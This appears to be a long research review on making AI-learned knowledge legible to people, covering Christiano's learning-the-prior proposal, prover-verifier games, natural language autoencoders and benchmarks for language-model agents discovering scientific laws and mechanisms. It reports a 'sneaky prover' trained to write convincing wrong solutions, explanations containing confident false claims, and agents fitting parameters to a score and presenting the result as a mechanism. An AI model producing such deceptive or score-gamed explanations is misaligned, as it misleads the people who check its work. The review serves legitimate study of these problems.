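Maximising a sum of log probabilities is the same as minimising a sum of bits, so Christiano's objective is a description length, L(H) + L(D|H), with a person as the decoder. L(H), the length of the notes, depends on how plausible the person finds them, and L(D|H), the length of the corrections, depends on the mistakes the person makes when using them. By Bayes's rule, the notes that minimise this total are also the ones the person would consider most probable after updating correctly on all the data.

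Changing the decoder can change which theory gives the shorter description. In the invented example of instrument readings, describing a million readings took fewer bits with the network than with the formula. If the decoder were a person with a pencil, they could apply the formula, but a printout of the network's weights wouldn't help them predict the readings. Each reading would still take 20 bits with the printout, so the network's total would rise from 4,160,000 bits to 20,160,000, which is longer than the plain list.

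The result depends on the person and their tools. With a computer, the same person could run the network, which would then score best again. Rule 30 is very short, but someone working by hand would need about a million steps to find the colour of a cell in the thousandth row. Familiar names, which helped people with the family relations in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, can also make a theory shorter by this measure.

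### Notes that are too long to judge

A full written account of what a large network has learned might be extremely long. Barnes says this would be true of a vision model's knowledge of images, and doubts that anyone could explain protein folding to people this way. Searching for the text would also be hard, because the calculus used to train networks does not work on words. Barnes suggests having people explore possible notes and training a model to imitate their exploration.

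AI assistants might help people use very long notes. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about what the notes imply for a case and quote the relevant passages, so the person has to read only those. Barnes acknowledges that this approach requires an assistant that reliably tries to do what people want. It also works better for making predictions than for judging whether the notes are plausible. A prediction may depend on a single page, but two pages that each look plausible can contradict each other, and someone who reads one at a time may never notice.

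The notes could also be partly a black box. For example, they could be a neural network with labels, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", that people use to interpret its results. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photos. With text alone, they would have to work through the image pixel by pixel, but with detectors for ears, tails and coats they could reason about the dog.

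The labels could be wrong. A network's snow detector would do just as well on the training photos if it were labelled "husky detector". Barnes hopes that people would catch this, since they would find it implausible for a husky detector to respond to snow but not to ears, tail or fur. That seems reasonable for dogs, but people have much weaker expectations about which parts of a protein should matter.

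### Instructions that people follow without understanding

The objective could favour notes without an explanation, because people can make good predictions by following a recipe. The Babylonian rule that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months is short and plausible, and anyone who can count can use it. If the data consist only of eclipse dates, adding an explanation based on the tilt of the Moon's orbit makes the notes longer and may hardly improve the predictions.

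*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a more extreme case. Suppose an AI system predicts a video by simulating the world at the level of atoms and reading the video directly off the simulation. Notes that let a person make the same predictions must include the facts about atoms. Adding a statement about how the atoms relate to people or computers makes the notes less probable without improving the predictions, so the search leaves it out. The person could predict every pixel without being able to tell whether someone in the video was tampering with the camera.

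Christiano noticed that this story was impossible as he had told it, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he thought the problem would remain if the system used a less detailed model that was still unfamiliar to people. He concluded that the simplest versions of the scheme could fail this way and went back to improving or replacing it.

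More varied data would help with the eclipses. If people also had to predict the motions of Jupiter's moons, a rule about 223 months wouldn't help them, but notes about gravity would improve their predictions enough to justify the notes' length. Researchers could also give people too little time to calculate, so that notes would help only if readers could see what follows from them. This would bring the objective closer to de Regt and Dieks's criterion, but it would also penalise good theories whose consequences take time to work out, including much of Newton's.

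### Losing to an unrestricted network

On new cases that resemble the training data, a network should usually predict at least as well as people using notes, because it can use any helpful pattern and not only those that people can read and apply. Barnes accepts that people may be worse at identifying a dog from written features than at a glance. Christiano considers this loss of accuracy a serious problem, because developers who accepted it would be at a disadvantage against competitors who did not.

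The result of the comparison can change when conditions change. In the dog example, suppose a fifth of the new photos show huskies on grass. A network that had learned the rule about snow would get about 79 per cent right, compared with 95 per cent for people with the better notes. A network might instead have learned the better rule, and nobody can tell in advance how often that will happen.

A researcher looking for a theory can accept some loss of accuracy if they know how large it is. They can measure the loss by training an unrestricted network on the same data and comparing accuracy, as Peterson and colleagues did with choices between gambles. A large gap could mean that the search for notes was poor or that no short notes predict the data well.

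### Training solutions that others can check

The full proposal still appears to be untested. To test it, researchers would need to search for notes, guided by people's judgements of both plausibility and consequences, and then run a trial in new conditions. Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, treats it as useful to think through rather than as a complete plan.

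The closest small-scale relative is probably the model of human learning in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023). A language model proposed hypotheses in ordinary English about numbers and sets, and the system weighted each one by a prior and by how well it fitted the examples. Fitting the prior to people's judgements made the system generalise more as people do and raised its average accuracy. People could already learn these concepts from a few examples, so the study did not test whether the method can find notes that teach people something new.

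Other researchers have trained language models to write for a weaker reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

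The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, played two roles. It was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful prover, and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the sneaky prover. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to write convincing solutions whether or not they were correct.

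Over the rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. But the prover was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

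Training worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that poor settings caused these two failures, but the results fit the idea that the choice of decoder shapes what the writer produces.

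*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check, and it reports no legibility tax. Both experiments dealt with checking one solution at a time, and a person can confirm every step of a calculation without learning a rule to use on the next problem.

### Descriptions that another network can decode

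Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come closer to searching for notes. One network reads a list of numbers from inside a language model, called an activation, and describes it in English. A second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the first network earns a higher reward the closer the result is to the original. A penalty keeps the writing close to its initial style (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In Christiano's terms, the second network replaces the person as decoder, and the style penalty is a weak substitute for judging whether the notes are plausible.

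A description can do well on this objective and still be partly false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions from 40 conversations. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The paper attributes this to training that rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, which a description can do even if some of its claims are wrong.

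More training does not necessarily solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal, for example, that a model made up an answer. All their measures improved early in training, but some got worse as it continued. Having people judge plausibility would remove absurd-looking claims, but probably not believable false ones.

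Another approach scores an explanation by how well an outside reader can use it to predict what a language model will do, a property called simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes this as a training objective. It gives the example of a model stating that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but the explanation is easy to use, because a reader who knew it could predict when the model would refuse too much or too little.

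Trained explanations can also mislead. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict what the trained models would do if the request were different. The explanations improved the weaker readers' predictions but made the stronger readers' predictions worse. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

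The readers in these tests are usually language models because studies with people are hard to run at scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict the answer from prior knowledge, without using the explanation. In that case, its success doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

### Scoring scientific explanations by forecasts

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to science. A language model acting as a scientist ran experiments in one of ten simulated settings, such as a population of predators and prey, then wrote an explanation of limited length. A second model, the novice, had to make predictions from the explanation without seeing the experiments. The limit on length and the novice's errors correspond roughly to the two parts of a description length. All the systems struggled, and letting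 one of them write statistical models did not reliably help. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and *BoxingGym* used the score to evaluate them rather than to train them.

A novice's good prediction may owe little to the explanation, so Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, used a stricter comparison. In 336 cases, an AI system explained how a planned change, such as describing molecules in more detail, would affect a machine-learning model. A forecaster, also a language model, then predicted the size of the effect in three conditions: with only a description of the change, with the matching explanation as well, or with an explanation borrowed from another case. If R is the average error in each condition, the explanation's value is

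R(description only) − R(matching explanation)

and the part that depends on its being about the right case is

R(borrowed explanation) − R(matching explanation)

In 72 cases that involved predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests, the errors were 0.02056 with only the description, 0.02041 with the matching explanation and 0.02023 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations came from very similar cases, so their slightly better result is not surprising. More importantly, the explanations did not clearly improve predictions over the description alone, and Ning and colleagues could not confirm an improvement in their other two sets of cases either.

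In the 72 molecule cases, the explanations made the forecaster more consistent. When it repeated a forecast, a matching explanation reduced the difference between the two answers by 64.5 per cent compared with no explanation, and a borrowed one reduced it by 59.1 per cent. Someone who looked only at this agreement could easily have concluded that the explanations were working. In the largest set, of 144 cases, matching explanations did not clearly improve consistency either.

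In a separate test with 40 more cases, the researchers gave the forecaster a mechanism they had written themselves and knew to be correct. The forecaster's average error was 2.60 percentage points lower than with the plain description, so it could use a good explanation.

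## Language-model agents set to discover laws and mechanisms

In *BoxingGym*, a language model chose its own experiments before explaining the results. Newer benchmarks set harder problems and leave more of the work to the model. They test agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run code, read the output and decide what to do next.

Suppose a benchmark's designers have hidden the force law F = k/r^1.5 in a simulator. A test might go like this:

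1. The agent reads a description of the task and of the tools it can use.
2. It chooses an experiment, such as releasing a body at distance 2, and the simulator returns a series of slightly noisy positions.
3. The agent writes code to fit candidate laws to the results. It may also run a symbolic regression program such as PySR.
4. It picks another experiment, ideally one for which the remaining candidates predict different results.
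5. When it is satisfied or has used up its budget, it submits a formula, usually as code, and sometimes a written account of the mechanism.

The designers can then test the formula's predictions on new data, compare the formula with the hidden law, or judge the explanation. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

### Keeping remembered laws out of the test

An agent that answers F = GMm/r² after looking at some orbits may have worked out the law or remembered it. *NewtonBench* (2025) alters known laws so that remembering them is not enough. For example, it makes gravity weaken as 1/r^1.5. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, and the 11 language models it tested showed a "clear but fragile" ability to find the altered laws.

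Researchers can also hide what the variables stand for. Part of LLM-SRBench, a collection of 239 equation-finding tasks, consists of known physics formulas rearranged into less familiar forms. Kepler's third law solved for the Sun's mass would be an example. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese-language article about two projects at Tsinghua University, the agent system SRHarness found 93.69 per cent of these equations. When the researchers removed the variables' names and the scientific background, it found 72.97 per cent, and the previous best system's score fell from 62.16 to 39.64 per cent.

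Both systems evidently relied on the vari names, but recall may not explain the whole drop, because names also help with ordinary scientific reasoning. An agent that knows one variable is a mass and another is a speed can rule out any formula that adds them together. A physicist given only unlabelled numbers would lose that help too.

SRHarness is software that gives a model tools for fitting and searching, records candidate formulas and their scores, and manages restarts. Without names, the same model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) found only 20.72 per cent of the equations when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose agent software. Codex with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 68.47 per cent. A score on such a test therefore depends on both the model and its software.

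In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured recall directly. They collected 118 problems from current research, each with real data and published formulas. Before showing 14 language models any data, they described the input and output variables and asked for the formula. All 14 models reproduced the best published formula for 11 of the problems, and none did for 46.

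The researchers then made a "parallel world" for each problem by adding a plausible new term to a published formula and hiding the result in a simulator. For an earthquake formula, the new term might describe how the ground absorbs shaking over distance. On the 11 best-known problems, the models recovered at least the published part of the formula 92 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent on the 46 that no model had recalled. But they recovered the whole altered law only 12 or 13 per cent of the time, however familiar the original was. All 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, but none found the added term. Memory seems to help an agent recover the known part of a law but not find the new part.

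### Good predictions from wrong laws

Altering a law penalises agents for trusting familiar laws, a habit that usually serves scientists well, because a small deviation from a well-tested law is more often a measurement error than a new law. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an agent a world in which the drag on a moving object grows as its speed to the power 1.6. In one trial, the agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but submitted the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. All five submissions in the drag trials, including this one, passed the test of predictions on new data, but only one had the right power.

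The opposite happened with gravity, which weakened as 1/r^2.3. The agent found the right power in four trials out of five, but only one of its laws passed the prediction test. In one run, it rejected the inverse-square law because the orbit's long axis was turning, an effect Newton had analysed for the Moon. By Newton's formula, a power of −2.3 would turn the axis of a nearly circular orbit by about 70 degrees per revolution, so the effect was easy to detect. Predicting positions many orbits ahead is harder because it also requires accurate constants. If they make the period 1 per cent too long, the predicted position is about 36 degrees off after ten orbits, even if the form of the law is right.

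Chauhan's results are preliminary because they come from one agent and 22 of 60 planned trials. Only two of those 22 used unaltered laws, so the results cannot show that familiarity caused the errors. They do show that a wrong law can pass a prediction test and that a correct law can fail one.

Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on real data. They gave each proposed formula a score for fit, usually

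fit = 1 − (formula's error)/(2 × best published formula's error)

A formula that matches the best published one scores 0.5, and a formula with half the published one's error scores 0.75. A separate validity score is the share of requirements from the scientific literature, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values, that the formula meets. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

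The researchers then compared pairs of models on the same problem. The better-fitting model also had the higher validity in only 53.6 per cent of 9,279 comparisons, where chance would give 50. This figure counts each tie in validity as half an agreement, which pulls it towards 50. If half of the pairs were ties, for example, the better-fitting model would have had the higher validity in 57 per cent of the rest, and if three quarters were ties, in 64 per cent. Agreement rose to 66.4 per cent for pairs with a large difference in fit. Fit is therefore weak evidence of validity.

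Models with better average fit on the real data also tended to recover more of the hidden laws in the parallel worlds (the correlation was 0.83). Across the 118 problems for GPT-6 alone, the correlation was only 0.06. A generally capable model does better on both, but its fit on a particular problem barely predicts whether it would recover the hidden law there.

Agents also have to recognise a good law when they have found one. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted a formula that predicted new data less well than another it had tried, by an average of 0.14 on the fit score. The gap was only 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among five of its own answers, 60 per cent of its choices were worse than another of the five on fit or validity and no better on the other.

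### From a law to its mechanism

A correct formula can still leave the mechanism open. In an invented example, a substance A turns into B at rate a, and B turns into C at rate b. Only C is measurable. If everything starts as A, the fraction that has become C after time t is

C(t) = 1 − (b e^(−at) − a e^(−bt))/(b − a)

Swapping a and b leaves this formula unchanged, so a fast step followed by a slow one gives the same measurements as a slow step followed by a fast one. But the amount of B differs between the two orders. If the rates are 10 and 1 per hour, B peaks at 77 per cent of the total when the fast step comes first and at 8 per cent when the slow step does.

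The Tsinghua researchers built MechBench to score the law and the mechanism separately. According to 机器之心, they created 512 problems by altering 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science in scientifically meaningful ways. The agent gets data and some scientific background, and must submit both the observable law and the hidden mechanism. The benchmark checks the mechanism by using it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone does not determine, such as the amount of B in the example.

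This check would be unfair if several mechanisms fitted all the information available to the agent. An agent that had to guess which of two steps was faster, for example, would be right half the time by luck. The researchers therefore looked for an equally reasonable rival to each altered mechanism that would give the same observations, and removed the problem if they found one. The problem can stay if the background states that the first step is faster. The search can't prove that no rival exists, since there may be mechanisms nobody thought to try.

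Benchmarks without such a check can mark a correct answer as wrong. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audited a published benchmark in which agents investigate invented physics by placing test particles. One of its worlds has a force defined by a "fractional operator" with a parameter α, and the scoring rules give a lower mark for calling the force an ordinary power law. But the force is exactly a power law,

F ∝ 1/r^(3 − 2α)

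so no experiment could tell the two answers apart. In another world, with a hidden extra dimension, the difficulty was the choice of experiment. The default arrangement of particles would give the dimension's size with a typical error of 1.19, far above the 0.30 that the rules allow, whereas a better arrangement would reduce the error to 0.026.

机器之心 gives MechBench results for a core set of 80 problems:

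| Agent | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism wrong although the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

On whole problems, Sol found 28 laws and 11 mechanisms, and Astra found 58 laws and 38 mechanisms. When the researchers gave Sol the correct law, it recovered 45 per cent of the mechanisms. Much of Sol's difficulty was therefore in finding the law, but it still failed on more than half of the problems when it had the law.

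MechBench's designers use Kepler and Newton to illustrate the difference between a law and a mechanism. Huygens complained that Newton's own law had no mechanism, so the boundary is less clear than the example suggests. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats scientific laws as mechanisms of exceptionally broad scope rather than separating the two. MechBench can score agents without a general definition because it checks whether they can calculate something the data do not show directly. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent has gone beyond a formula for the data, but it does not test whether a person could follow the agent's account.

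### EurekaBench and the comparison with human scientists

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, whereas MechBench's designers had built the mechanisms and knew every answer. Ten of the problems are in neuroscience, and the others are in astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. One concerns ARC, a planned fusion reactor. Two models of how heat moves through its plasma give matching predictions of how well the plasma holds its energy, but their predictions of the reactor's power differ by a factor of two. The agent has to run simulations and find out why.

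It submits a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions from the mechanism, and a log of its experiments. These receive three scores:

- *Constraints.* The mechanism must not contradict basic facts that specialists in the field take for granted.
- *Prediction.* The program has to predict measurements that the agent has not seen.
- *Insight.* The benchmark has 306 yes-or-no questions about what each mechanism should explain. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, the mechanism should explain why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched.

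Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the constraints and the insight. They can run more simulations but must not change the mechanism. They should answer yes only if they can show step by step how the insight follows from the mechanism.

| Source of the mechanisms | Prediction | Insight | Problems with a failed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
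| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Astra came within 1.4 percentage points of the human solutions on prediction but was 40.3 points behind on insight. Geng and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists in prediction, since none did so on average. They attribute the large gap in insight to agents treating discovery as optimising a score. In a problem about how a worm searches for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched a target, then presented the result as a mechanism. On the ARC problem, Fable noticed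 that one of its results might come from a minimum value built into the simulation, but did not lower the minimum to check.

#### What the human score means

The human score of 69.7 per cent comes from the best solutions researchers have so far, often after years of work, whereas the agents had four hours, one graphics processor and at most 1,000 rounds of experiments per problem. The specialists who helped write the insight questions drew some of them from those human solutions, and a published mechanism is bound to do well on questions about what it explains. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get no credit for finding something interesting in another direction. The human score therefore measures how much current knowledge covers, and a team of scientists starting afresh with four hours would probably score much lower.

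The judging may have inflated the agents' scores. Specialists who reviewed some of the submissions thought the language-model judges had been too generous, and a fusion expert compared Fable's work on ARC to that of a master's student. Fable's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent when the judges could not use the simulator and had to find each insight already stated and tested in the agent's own work. The judges had evidently worked out almost half of the credited insights themselves. This partly counts in favour of the mechanisms, because a good theory lets its readers draw new conclusions. But these readers were language models with a simulator, so the score does not show what a human scientist could have concluded.

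Some of the tasks also seem to have been unclear. In a problem about how worms steer and turn, Astra reported that the simulator gave only the voltages and calcium levels of single cells, that nobody had defined how to calculate the steering signal from them, and that it had asked for clarification. It submitted its work as "a checkpoint, not a successful scientific or executable submission". Fable submitted a full account of the same behaviour. Geng and colleagues count both as failures because neither agent tested the behaviour itself. But agents get no credit under yes-or-no scoring for admitting that the evidence is insufficient, so part of Astra's lower insight score may reflect caution.

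The comparison among agents is more reliable than the comparison with people, because all the agents worked under the same limits. Fable and Astra tied on prediction but were 13 points apart on insight. Within each problem, the agents' rankings on prediction and insight were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). When two agents differed on both scores, the better predictor had the lower insight score about 40 per cent of the time.

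### Testing an explanation through another reader

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) gave the language model that reads an agent's hypothesis less room to add ideas of its own. They took mechanisms from published papers in 14 fields and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in unrelated real data sets. They replaced specialised terms with neutral ones so that the agent could not recognise the source. The agent studies the data and writes a hypothesis. The second model, which sees the hypothesis but not the data, then predicts whether a result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes.

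| What the second model received | Easy tasks correct | Hard tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypothesis from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The first two rows show that the reader can use a good explanation, so the agents' lower scores are mostly due to their hypotheses. On the hard tasks, the other three models tested as general agents scored between 28 and 34 per cent, below the score for a mechanism from a different task. The researchers counted each missing answer as no hypothesis, which lowered the models' scores. Simple trends also point the wrong way in the hard tasks. If a treatment usually raises a result but lowers it in patients who have had it before, an agent that reports only the overall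 rise will mislead the reader about those patients.

Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents summaries of how the results varied with the conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but both agents gained 10 percentage points on a subset of 40 tasks. Like Sol on MechBench, they had missed patterns that they could partly explain once someone pointed them out.

### Comparing older and newer models

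These results could reflect a lasting gap, in which training for correct answers makes models better at prediction without making them much better at explanation. Or explanation could simply be harder, in which case newer models should improve at it later. The benchmarks that tested more than one generation give some evidence:

| Benchmark and models | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
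| MechBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Laws | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| | Mechanisms | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| EurekaBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Prediction | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| | Insight | 25.9% | 29.4% |
| EurekaBench, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Prediction | 42.7% | 47.4% |
| | Insight | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| Real and parallel worlds, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 | Scientific validity | 81.8% | 82.9% |
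| | Hidden structure | 58.3% | 72.5% |

MechBench gives the best support for a lag. The gap between laws and mechanisms grew slightly, from 21 to 25 percentage points, but this was because Astra found so many more laws. Among the problems where the law was right, the share with the right mechanism rose from 36 to 57 per cent. Astra recovered slightly more mechanisms from the data alone than Sol had when given the correct law. On the hardest problems, which had five alterations to the mechanism, Astra recovered half of the laws but only an eighth of the complete mechanisms.

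EurekaBench points both ways. From Sol to Astra, prediction improved more than insight did. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, insight rose by 15.5 points and prediction by only 4.7, so a model can gain insight without gaining much accuracy. (Fable belongs to a different line of models from Opus, so it isn't strictly a successor.)

In the parallel worlds, GPT-6 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden structure, but Huang and colleagues could not establish an improvement in fit or scientific validity. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between those two, scored 48.1 per cent on hidden structure, lower than GPT-5.5.

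The results are hard to reconcile with a fixed gap, although they cover only a few pairs of models. Progress looks fastest where an explanation has a definite right answer. In MechBench, a calculation can check a hidden mechanism, and developers already know how to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. EurekaBench also requires an agent to decide which consequences of its mechanism are worth exploring, which no calculation can settle.

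An experiment with Fable fits this explanation. On two of the problems, Geng and colleagues told Fable that a good mechanism should also be useful for further research, which raised the insight part of its combined score by 10.0 and 7.9 points. Giving it the insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points, so it could evidently answer many of them once it had them. Scientists facing a new phenomenon have no such list, and in the gluon work, too, physicists chose the problem.

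Geng and colleagues propose rewarding agents during training for testing their mechanisms and supporting their insights with experiments. A program can check whether an agent ran a test, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the insight follows from it. If language models judge this, the training could also reward confident conclusions that the evidence does not support. EurekaBench's judges sometimes seem to have accepted such conclusions.
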